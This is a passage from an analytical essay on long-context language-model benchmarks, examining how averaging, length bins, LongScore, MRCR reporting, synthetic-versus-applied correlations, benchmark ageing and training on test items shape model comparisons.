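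Hsieh and colleagues say that the weights should ideally come from the lengths people actually use. A user who knows their own mix of lengths can calculate which model has the higher weighted average. The 70B Llama leads the 8B model by 1.0 point at 4,000 tokens and trails it by 10.4 at 128,000. If all of a user's inputs have one of these two lengths, the 8B model has the higher average when more than about 9% of them are long.

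An average also depends on how the testers treat lengths a model can't handle. Together's model, with a window of 32,000 tokens, scored zero at the two longest lengths, so its equal-weight average is 50.3, far below LWM's 72.8. Over the four lengths that fit into both windows, their averages are almost equal, at 75.4 and 75.9.

### When one length dominates the average

RULER has the same number of items at every length. Benchmarks made from natural documents usually have more items at some lengths than others, so the most common length gets the most weight in the average, even though no one chose that weighting. *100-LongBench* examined this effect by testing models extended by five different methods on LongBench. Most inputs in the MultiNews summarization task are under 4,000 tokens, and each model's average on the task was close to its score on those short inputs.

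Suppose 80% of the items are short, 15% are medium and 5% are long, and a model scores 60%, 45% and 20% on them. Its average is 55.75%. If a new method doubles the model's score on the long items, the average rises by one point, which most readers would dismiss.

The paper also points out that methods that compress the input to a fixed size leave shorter items uncompressed. If a method compresses inputs to 4,000 tokens and most items are shorter than that, the average score is a poor measure of how much compression hurts performance.

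*LongLeader* tried to prevent this kind of imbalance. Its 128K set contains all the tasks in its 32K set plus a smaller number of longer ones. The researchers therefore averaged each model's results separately for the 32K tasks and the longer tasks, then gave the two averages equal weight. Mixtral and Mistral came first and second on the 32K set, ahead of Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 2.1, but both Claude models ranked above them on the 128K set.

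The researchers put this down to Claude's ability to handle longer contexts, but the size of the gap also reflects a scoring decision. Only the 128K set has logical reasoning tasks, and Mixtral and Mistral have no score on them. The published averages treat the missing scores as zero:

| Model | Published average, six task types | Average of the five types all models took |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 41.0 | 45.1 |
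| Claude 2.1 | 33.4 | 35.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 28.9 | 34.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.0 | 32.4 |

Without the zeros, Claude 2.1 still leads Mixtral, but by 1.3 points instead of 4.6. Few people would switch models for an advantage that small.

### LongScore and base ability

Equal numbers of items at every length still leave an average that rewards models for being good at short inputs. In a counting task that *100-LongBench* uses as an example, Qwen2.5-7B has a higher average than Llama-3.1-8B, although Llama does better at 128,000 and 255,000 tokens. To separate the two abilities, the paper proposes a measure called LongScore. It first takes a model's base ability *B*, the average of its scores at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens. If *S* is the score at some longer length, then

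LongScore = (*S* − *B*) / *B*.

A model that scores 80% on short inputs and 60% at 64,000 tokens has a LongScore of −25% at that length, so it has lost a quarter of its base ability. The table shows the paper's results on its own benchmark, which combines articles from existing datasets. The last two columns are averages over five lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

| Model | Base ability | Average score | Average LongScore |
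|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.1 (1st) | 40.7 (1st) | −31.1 (4th) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4 (2nd) | 39.8 (2nd) | −30.6 (3rd) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0 (3rd) | 36.3 (3rd) | −17.4 (1st) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.7 (4th) | 20.4 (4th) | −28.8 (2nd) |

The average score ranks the models in the same order as their base ability, while LongScore changes every model's position. The researchers also applied LongScore to four models from Hsieh and colleagues' results, using the score at 4,000 tokens as base ability. Yi 34B moved above Llama 3.1 70B, and LWM moved above Phi3-medium.

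Llama-3.1-8B's rise to first place is reasonable, since its score fell much less than the Qwen models' scores and ended up only a few points below them. Llama-3.2-1B's second place is harder to accept. Qwen2.5-14B scored 40.7 on long inputs, which is twice Llama-3.2-1B's score on long inputs and well above its score on short ones. Qwen2.5-14B ranks lower because its higher score on short inputs left more room for a drop.

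The problem gets worse near the chance level. On a test with four options, a model that scores 30% on short inputs and 25% on long ones has fallen from just above chance to chance, and its LongScore is −17%. A model that falls from 90% to 70% has a LongScore of −22%, so it ranks below the first model. Correcting the scores for chance first would give −100% and −31%, which would correctly rank the second model higher.

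Weak models also have noisier LongScores, because the formula divides the sampling error by their low base ability. The benchmark has 100 items per task at each length, so a score of 20% has a standard error of 4 points, which is a fifth of a base ability of 20%. At 90%, the standard error is 3 points, or a thirtieth of a base ability of 90%. The researchers acknowledge that the measure needs fairly strong base ability and can fluctuate without it.

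That limitation affects one of the researchers' own tests. They compared PI and NTK, two ways of extending a context window, on models with base abilities of only 19.2 and 19.4. The average scores were 13.9 and 15.8, about two points apart, while the LongScores were −27.7% and −18.4%, more than nine points apart. The researchers take the wider gap as a sign that LongScore distinguishes methods better. But LongScore divides by base ability, here about 0.19, which makes every difference about five times as large, including differences due to chance. NTK's lead also comes entirely from the longest length. PI was slightly ahead at the four shorter lengths, and the scores at the longest, 0.4 for PI and 12.9 for NTK, are more informative than either average.

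LongScore is more useful for the problem that motivated it, comparing methods of extending a model's context. If one laboratory has extended a Llama model and another a Qwen model, applying both methods to the same model may cost too much. Comparing the share of base ability that each model keeps is a fair substitute as long as the base abilities are high. LongScore doesn't help someone choosing a model, because a model with a low base score can keep a large share of it and still give few correct answers.

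### How laboratories report MRCR

By 2026, MRCR had become the long-context test that laboratories quoted most often, and they reported it in ways that are easy to confuse. Each item is a long conversation in which a user repeatedly asks a chatbot for short pieces of writing. Some requests are identical, so the user might ask several times for a formal letter about planning. At the end, the model has to write a given random string and then reproduce one of these letters, such as the second, word for word. The score is the character-by-character similarity between the model's text and the original, or zero if the string is missing. A model that copies the wrong letter may therefore still get a little credit.

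OpenAI has published a set of MRCR items sorted into bins that double in length, and other laboratories use it too. Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 cover two separate bins. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* uses the same two bins as OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra. Google's model cards, which call the test GDM-MRCR, give an average score for lengths up to 128,000 tokens, and some also give a score at a million tokens.

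Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* explained that the 128k score was cumulative so that readers could compare it with earlier results, and that the score at a million tokens was "pointwise", measured at that length alone, to show what the model could do at full length. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gives only the cumulative average, although the model accepts a million tokens.

| Model document (2026) | Lengths behind each MRCR score |
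|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | 128k–256k; 524k–1,024k |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, July | Average up to 128k; 1M |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, August | Average up to 128k |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 256k–512k; 512k–1M |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 256k–512k; 512k–1M |

The choice of input lengths can change which model looks better. In the July figures from Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Gemini 3.5 Flash by 84.9% to 77.3% on the average up to 128,000 tokens. At a million tokens, Pro scores 26.3% and Flash 26.6%. Based on this test, someone with very long inputs would have no reason to pay more for the Pro model. Gemini 3.6 Flash is 6.9 points ahead of the Pro model on the average and 27.7 points ahead at a million tokens.

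The gap between two models can also change from one bin to another. On Meta's page, Muse Spark 1.3 scores 98.5% in the first bin and 98.1% in the second, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scores 91.5% and 73.8%. Muse Spark's lead therefore grows from 7.0 points to 24.3. A laboratory could make its model look better by reporting only the more favorable bin, although Meta reported both.

A cumulative average can even be higher for the model that scores worse at the labelled length. Google's cards don't break the average down, but *Randomized YaRN* reports MRCR scores for every bin. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on short conversations in several ways, including ordinary fine-tuning and a method that gave the tokens randomly chosen position numbers from a larger range to prepare the model for longer inputs.

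| Training method | 4k–8k | 8k–16k | 16k–32k | 32k–64k | 64k–128k | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 99.8 | 96.6 | 74.6 | 54.5 | 31.7 | 71.4 |
| Random positions | 81.7 | 59.2 | 67.7 | 64.6 | 52.8 | 65.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning wins by 6.2 points on the score reported as "128k (average)" but loses by 21.1 points in the 64,000 to 128,000 token bin. The exact gaps are uncertain because each bin has about 30 items, but the first row shows that an average of 71% is a poor guide to performance on conversations of 100,000 tokens.

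Readers do mix up the two kinds of score. A 2026 article by the company CodingFleet presents Gemini 3.1 Pro's average score on conversations of up to 128,000 tokens as its score between 128,000 and 256,000, and then calls its drop at a million tokens the steepest of any model. The average includes short conversations, on which models usually do best, so the score at 128,000 tokens was probably lower, and the later drop smaller, than the article suggests.

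A curve that stops early can mislead in a similar way. In *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5.2 at first seemed almost unbeatable at finding needles, scoring 98.2% on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but the author then noticed that its results ended at 256,000. GPT-5.4, which accepts a million tokens, scored 36.6% between 512,000 and a million. GPT-5.2's high scores on short inputs can't show how it would have done at that length.

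Published scores for the same model can differ even when the test and length bin are the same. Anthropic lists two MRCR scores for GPT-5.2 between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, 70.0% from OpenAI and 63.9% from an outside evaluator. Google DeepMind's July card gives Claude Sonnet 5 an average of 71.6%, and its August card gives 81.5%, while Gemini 3.6 Flash has 91.8% on both. Gemini's lead over Claude fell from about 20 points to about 10. A different reasoning setting or a corrected run could explain the change in Claude's score, and either would be a reason not to combine scores from different cards.

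Averages can also be hard to recognise from their labels. Anthropic reports results for "GraphWalks 1M", a version of the link-following test. The set has 100 problems with about 256,000 tokens and 100 with about 1,024,000, and the published score covers all of them. Because Anthropic also gives the score on the shorter half, a reader can work out the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 71.1% overall at finding which points link to a given one, and 95.1% on the shorter problems. Its score on the longer ones must have been about

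2 × 71.1 − 95.1 = 47.1%.

On the other task, finding all the points a set number of steps away, it scored 41.2% overall and 61.5% on the shorter problems, which implies 20.9% on the longer ones. CodingFleet's article lists GraphWalks averages like these as results at a million tokens.

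## Realism, ageing and training on the test

All of these comparisons assume that a benchmark's scores reflect how well a model would do the work a user has in mind. Generators give a tester the most control over length, but they fill their inputs with random tables, invented variables and repeated sentences about grass, which few users send. Hsieh and colleagues meant RULER tasks such as variable tracking to stand in for real work with long texts, but they acknowledge that they had too few realistic tasks with easily graded answers to check whether the substitutes were valid. They describe RULER as a convenient check of behaviour and say that nobody should prefer it to more realistic tests such as NoCha, in which a model judges whether statements about novels are true.

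### Do synthetic scores predict applied ones?

The *HELMET* benchmark (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) has one category of synthetic tasks, in which the model finds needles, and six categories closer to real use. Yen, Gao and colleagues ranked 35 models on each kind of task at 128,000 tokens and compared the rankings, a check that RULER lacked. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

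| | Learning from examples | Answers with citations | Re-ranking passages | Questions on long documents | Summaries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain needle test | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| RULER, all tasks | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| HELMET's synthetic tasks | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Questions on retrieved passages | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

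Yen and colleagues conclude that synthetic tasks predict performance on real ones poorly. This is fair for the plain needle test. Most models scored close to 100 or close to zero on it, so the test could not rank the models within each group.

The criticism of RULER is harsh, because RULER and questions on long documents, an applied task, have the same average correlation (0.74) with the other four columns. Both averages are low mainly because learning from examples correlates at no more than 0.51 with any other applied category. No single task, synthetic or not, predicts all the others well.

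For quick tests during development, Yen and colleagues recommend questions on retrieved passages, the last row of the table. Their average correlation is only 0.03 above RULER's, a small difference given that a single correlation of 0.75 over 35 models has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.56 to 0.87. Their lead is clearer on long documents, at 0.92 to RULER's 0.79.

Yen and colleagues also distrust RULER because it ranked Gemini 1.5 Flash above the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. But the technical report *Jamba-1.5* (2024) found that Gemini Pro often refused to answer RULER's questions or gave no answer, which could explain the ranking. Yen and colleagues are also suspicious of another benchmark because the 8B version of Llama 3.1 beat the 70B on it. Yet the 8B model also beat the 70B on HELMET's own retrieved passages at 128,000 tokens, by 59.5 to 56.2, so a surprising ranking isn't enough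 to discredit a test.

The 35 models range from small open ones to GPT-4o, and almost any hard test will put such different models in roughly the right order. A high correlation over the whole range therefore doesn't guarantee that the test can help someone choose between two similar models.

### Why S3Eval's correlations do not settle the matter

Lei and colleagues report much higher correlations for S3Eval. Its Pearson correlation with WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables, was 0.991. The Kendall correlation was 0.936, which means that the same model scored higher on both tests in about 97% of pairs. Some of that agreement comes from S3Eval's design, because Lei and colleagues used the SQL versions of WikiTableQuestions' questions to match the difficulty. But S3Eval also correlated strongly with BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and HumanEval, a programming test, neither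 of which is about tables.

All of this is good evidence that running queries on a table reflects general ability, but it doesn't extend to long inputs. The tables had 15 rows, inputs averaged only 1,200 tokens, and BBH and HumanEval also use short inputs. In S3Eval's own tests by length, Claude clearly outscored ChatGPT only on longer inputs, which no score on a small table could have predicted. To support S3Eval as a long-context test, someone would have to correlate its scores on tables of, say, 128,000 tokens with scores on applied tasks of the same length, as Yen and colleagues did for RULER.

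### Applied tasks with adjustable length in HELMET

HELMET's applied tasks also have an adjustable length. For questions on retrieved passages, HELMET keeps the question and the passage with the answer, then adds as many other passages as fit. It finds these by searching for the question, so they are on related subjects, and it leaves out any that contain the answer. For learning from examples, it adds more examples. For questions on long documents and for summaries, it starts from very long texts, mostly novels and legal files, and cuts off the end.

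These methods change the tasks in different ways, as GPT-4o's scores from 2024 show:

| Category | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k | 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic recall | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Retrieved passages | 73.9 | 74.0 | 72.4 | 71.5 | 70.2 |
| Citations | 45.4 | 46.7 | 45.4 | 45.4 | 44.3 |
| Re-ranking | 86.9 | 80.5 | 68.5 | 58.4 | 50.0 |
| Long documents | 41.8 | 48.1 | 50.8 | 55.5 | 59.3 |
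| Summaries | 28.3 | 34.3 | 38.9 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
| Learning from examples | 82.6 | 85.9 | 87.2 | 86.8 | 86.3 |
| Average | 65.5 | 67.1 | 66.2 | 65.4 | 64.8 |

The average is almost flat, but only because large changes cancel out. Re-ranking got harder because there were more passages to sort. The long-document and summarization tasks got easier, probably because the short versions lacked much of the necessary information. In one set of questions about novels, the median text is 191,000 tokens long, so cutting a typical novel to 8,000 tokens leaves about 4% of it and often removes the answer. The tasks with retrieved passages come closest to testing length alone, since the question and its evidence stay the same. GPT-4o lost 3.7 points on them.

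Yen and colleagues also tested two of their design choices, starting with the kind of distractor. They measured how well three simpler tasks correlated with questions about novels, which they used as a sample of real work. The correlation was 0.63 for the plain needle test, 0.81 for a RULER task with distracting needles, and 0.88 for HotpotQA questions with retrieved passages. Lookalike text therefore seems to make a synthetic task more realistic as well as harder.

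The second choice was the scoring rule. Many benchmarks score summaries with ROUGE, which counts words and phrases shared with a reference summary. On one set of summaries at 128,000 tokens, GPT-4o scored 17.0 and Llama-3.1-8B 17.3 under ROUGE. When GPT-4o checked the same summaries claim by claim, its own scored 32.9 and Llama's 15.3. Human checks of the claims agreed closely with GPT-4o's judgements, which eases the concern that a model might grade its own work generously. As the input grew from 8,000 tokens, GPT-4o's score more than doubled under this method but barely changed under ROUGE.

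### Padding with documents of the same kind

*100-LongBench* lengthens its inputs with documents that suit the same task. For a question about a scientific paper, it adds articles from other question-answering datasets until the input is just under the target length, then shuffles them all. For a summary, it adds other documents that people might want summarised. *100-LongBench* argues that this resembles ordinary use, in which an input often combines several related texts. That describes a folder of search results fairly well, but not a single long contract.

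The benchmark also filters out questions that a model can answer from memory. The researchers ask each question without any text and discard the question if the answer scores above a threshold. This filter tests only the model used, so a newer model may be able to answer some of the remaining questions from memory.

To check that the benchmark is reliable, the paper compares two sizes of model in each of three families and finds that the larger one generally scores higher. This would catch a test that produces random scores, but it is a weak check because most tests of general ability would pass it, even if they depended very little on length. The paper tries to address that problem separately with LongScore.

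### Generated biographies

LongBioBench, the benchmark in *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models*, generates natural-sounding text instead of collecting it. The whole input consists of short biographies of invented people, with sentences such as "The hobby of Andrew Xavier Jimenez is radio-controlled model collecting." One biography is the needle and the others are the haystack. A program writes the biographies from templates, so the tester can set any length and always knows the answer. Harder versions ask for several facts at once, vary the wording, or require the model to compare people's ages.

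When the researchers tested two models without the biographies, neither could answer the questions, so memory cannot explain their scores. Almost all models were close to perfect on most of the tasks at 2,000 tokens, so errors on longer inputs mostly come from the added text.

Across 12 models at 128,000 tokens, LongBioBench's scores correlated at 0.853 with HELMET's and at 0.559 with RULER's. The paper presents this as a sign that its invented biographies are closer to real tasks than to other synthetic ones. But with so few models, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.55 to 0.96 and 0 to 0.86, so the difference could be due to chance.

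The researchers then placed the needle biographies in essays by Paul Graham, the haystack of the original needle test. On the simplest task, one Qwen model scored 7.9% lower when the needles were among other biographies than when they were in essays. On harder tasks, it scored 28.3% and 88.9% lower. The researchers attribute the gap to a biography standing out in the middle of an essay, which gives the model a shortcut. That is probably part of the reason, but the essays also contain no other biographies that the model could confuse with the needles. Mixing a few biographies into the essays could show how much each factor contributes to the gap.

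Numbers were easy for some models to retrieve. Three models did best on birth dates, and some were better at calculating the age difference between two people than at retrieving two facts about them. The calculation also requires two facts, but ages are numbers, while the other facts are often text. Tests that hide "magic numbers", as RULER does, will make such models look better at retrieval than they are.

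### How RULER has aged

Natural documents become too short as context windows grow. Yen and colleagues looked at four datasets from ZeroSCROLLS, a 2023 benchmark, and the longest text had 33,000 tokens, a small part of a current window. Generated inputs avoid this problem because they can be made longer. Hsieh and colleagues published RULER in April 2024 with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, and by August the Jamba-1.5 report included RULER results at 256,000 tokens.

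A task can become too easy even when its inputs are lengthened. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, scored at or near 100% on RULER's single-needle tasks with inputs of 128,000 tokens. Scores on the other tasks still differed between the methods the paper compares. The paper's method beat ordinary attention by about ten points when the model had to return several values, but did worse on variable tracking.

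Stronger models have used up more of the benchmark. *Merlin* (2026) ran three of the tasks on commercial models, with 50 items at each of two lengths:

| Model and task | 8k | 16k |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, needle among lookalike needles | 100 | 100 |
| Claude, questions requiring two passages | 76 | 74 |

Neither row is much evidence of how length affects performance. Gemini has no room to do better, and Claude's one extra mistake at 16,000 tokens is negligible next to the 12 it made at 8,000. Those 12 may come from difficult questions, or from strict string matching that rejects good answers. Both lengths are short for these models, so the tasks could still become hard at 500,000 tokens.

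A tester can also make a generated task harder at the same length, as RULERv2 does. But after each such change, new scores are not comparable with old ones.

### How LongBench v2 has aged

LongBench v2 is still long enough for current models. Its documents run to two million words, and *LEAPS* had to cut them to 512,000 tokens so that commercial models would accept them. Scores are also still well below 100%. *LongHarness Bench* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol 50 of the questions, with documents of 90,000 to 128,000 tokens. The model answered 62% correctly when it read the text directly, and between 60% and 68% with the four harnesses in the same test, a range of only four questions.

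For comparison, Bai and colleagues report that o1-preview scored 57.7% on the whole benchmark in 2024. The two results come from different sets of questions, one of only 50, so comparing them can't establish how much models have improved. If the best scores stay near this level, the remaining questions may be very hard, or some of the reference answers may be wrong. To find out, someone would have to recheck the questions that every strong model misses.

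The official test procedure is more visibly dated than the documents. It cuts every input to 120,000 tokens and gives the model 1,024 tokens for its reasoning, while many newer models accept longer inputs and write far more before answering. *RidgeFill* (2026), which proposes a faster way of processing long inputs, reports a score of 38.6% for an unmodified model under this procedure. The script found no answer to grade for 189 of the 503 questions. The model answered 194 of the other 314 correctly, or 62%.

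Its scores were 46.1% in the short bin, 38.1% in the medium bin and 26.9% in the long bin. Scores seem to fall steadily with length, though missing answers may account for part of the drop if they were more common with long documents.

Some testers change the set of questions. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives results for all 503 questions and for a filtered set of 416. The filter removes 40% of the questions about code and none of the questions about past conversations. This changes the mix of tasks, so a score on the filtered set is not comparable with a published score on the full set.

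### Leaked questions and practised tasks

A fixed question and its answer can leak into a model's training data. The benchmark then partly measures memory, and the tester may never find out. Some researchers also train on benchmark questions deliberately. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* trained on all 116 LongBench v2 questions with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens and tested on those with longer inputs. The experiment is sound, but nobody could fairly test the resulting models on those 116 questions.

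A generator can make new items for every test, so a model can't have memorised them, but it may have been trained on the same task. With BestAnswer, a model could also have memorised the answers, because Stack Overflow shows publicly which answer the questioner accepted. A laboratory could also build thousands of similar items for training.

Lei and colleagues tested how much practice helps on S3Eval. They took StarCoder-1B, a small model that could not run SQL queries on tables, and trained it on one million generated examples. They then tested it on three kinds of items:

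- tables from the training data
- new tables in the same format, with various numbers of rows and columns
- new query templates

The model did much worse on new tables of every size than on the ones it had seen, and its score also dropped substantially on new templates. Lei and colleagues conclude that a tester can still measure a heavily trained model's ability by writing templates it has not practised.

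This works only while the new templates stay out of the training data. If each tester invents new templates, the scores are hard to compare, but if everyone uses the same ones, laboratories can train their models on them. StarCoder-1B is also very small, and a larger model might have learned a more general skill from the same million examples.

### Training on short inputs and testing on long ones

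Two papers from 2026 trained models on short versions of long-context tasks and tested them on longer versions. *Randomized YaRN* compared ordinary fine-tuning with its own method, which gives tokens position numbers from a gradually widening range. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's average scores at lengths longer than those used in training. In BABILong, the model has to combine three facts hidden in a long text.

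| Benchmark | Training examples | Trained at | Tested at | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Randomized YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BABILong | About 4,000 | Up to 8k | 16k–128k | 20.7 | 83.6 | 90.3 |
| MRCR | 60 | 4k–8k | 8k–128k | 26.3 | 64.4 | 72.7 |
| LongBench v2 | 116 | Up to 32k | 32k–128k | 33.6 | – | 41.2 |

Scores rose by 46 to 70 points on the two generated benchmarks and by less than 8 on the natural one, LongBench v2. The number of examples can't be the main reason for the gap, since MRCR had the fewest. Generated items follow one pattern that a model can learn from a few dozen cases, while LongBench v2's questions have little in common.

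Most of the gain on BABILong came from learning the task. Before training, the model scored 20.3 with almost no added text and 18.7 at 128,000 tokens. After ordinary fine-tuning, it scored 95.4 and 63.0. The effect of length was clear only after training because the untrained model scored poorly at both lengths. With Randomized YaRN, the scores were 89.5 and 83.9, so this method also helped the model handle longer inputs.

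*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, from November 2026, covered longer inputs. It trained a Qwen3 model on short versions of six tasks together, once without a harness and once in a harness called a recursive language model. In this harness, the long text stays outside the model, which writes programs to search it and passes pieces to fresh copies of itself. The last two columns show percentage scores before and after training.

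| Task | Trained at | Tested at | Model alone | Model in the harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR | 32k–64k | 2M–4M | 0 → 1 | 2 → 88 |
| GraphWalks | Up to 128k | 256k–1M | 8 → 8 | 30 → 98 |
| LongBench Pro | 32k | 256k | 30 → 37 | 26 → 40 |
| Oolong | 32k | 256k | 32 → 32 | 32 → 60 |
| Oolong, pairs of lines | 8k | 32k | 24 → 28 | 18 → 75 |
| BestAnswer | 8k | 128k | 28 → 36 | 24 → 46 |

For BestAnswer, the training set had 798 questions and the test set had 50 others. After training, the number of correct answers rose from 12 to 23 with the harness (22 percentage points) and from 14 to 18 with the model alone (8 points). Each gain has a standard error of about 9 points, ignoring that the same questions were used before and after training. The first gain is probably real, but the second could be chance.

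Yet a score of 46% at 128,000 tokens doesn't mean the model can read that much text that well. The harness lets it split the candidates into batches for its copies to judge, so no copy has to read the whole list. MRCR and GraphWalks need even less reading, because a short program can solve them at any length. In a similar harness that allowed programs but not calls to copies, the same training raised the GraphWalks score from 14% to 84%. Results from a harness are useful to people who will use that harness, but they should be reported separately from results for a model reading the text directly.

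Training the model on one task did not always help with another. Training in the harness on GraphWalks alone raised its GraphWalks score to 96% but left BestAnswer at 20%, slightly below where it started. Training on LongBench Pro alone raised BestAnswer to 42%, almost as much as training on all six tasks did.

The paper also reports how the model trained on the six tasks performed on eight other long-context benchmarks. In the harness, its average rose from 22% to 68% on the six practised tasks, but only from 15.3% to 22.3% on the other eight. The eight are harder, which may account for some of the difference. Even so, judging the training by the practised tasks would have greatly overstated the improvement elsewhere, even though every test input was longer than the training inputs.
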